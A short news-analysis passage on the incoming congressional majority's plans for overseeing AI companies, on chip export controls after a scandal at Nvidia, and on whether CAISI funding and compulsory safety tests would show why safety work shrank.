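The new majority's plans cover oversight of AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. Representative Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, though some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. On China, the two parties again agreed most quickly about security. After a scandal at Nvidia involving a customer accused of helping to get restricted chips to China, members of both parties pushed for stricter export controls in the annual defence bill.

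The new Congress will make it easier to tell whether safety work shrank because of the change of party in 2025 or because of the race with China. If Congress gives CAISI more money and makes some of the voluntary tests compulsory while competition with China continues, the change of party will look like the main reason. If Democrats also decide that such tests would slow the country down too much, the race will look more important than it does now.
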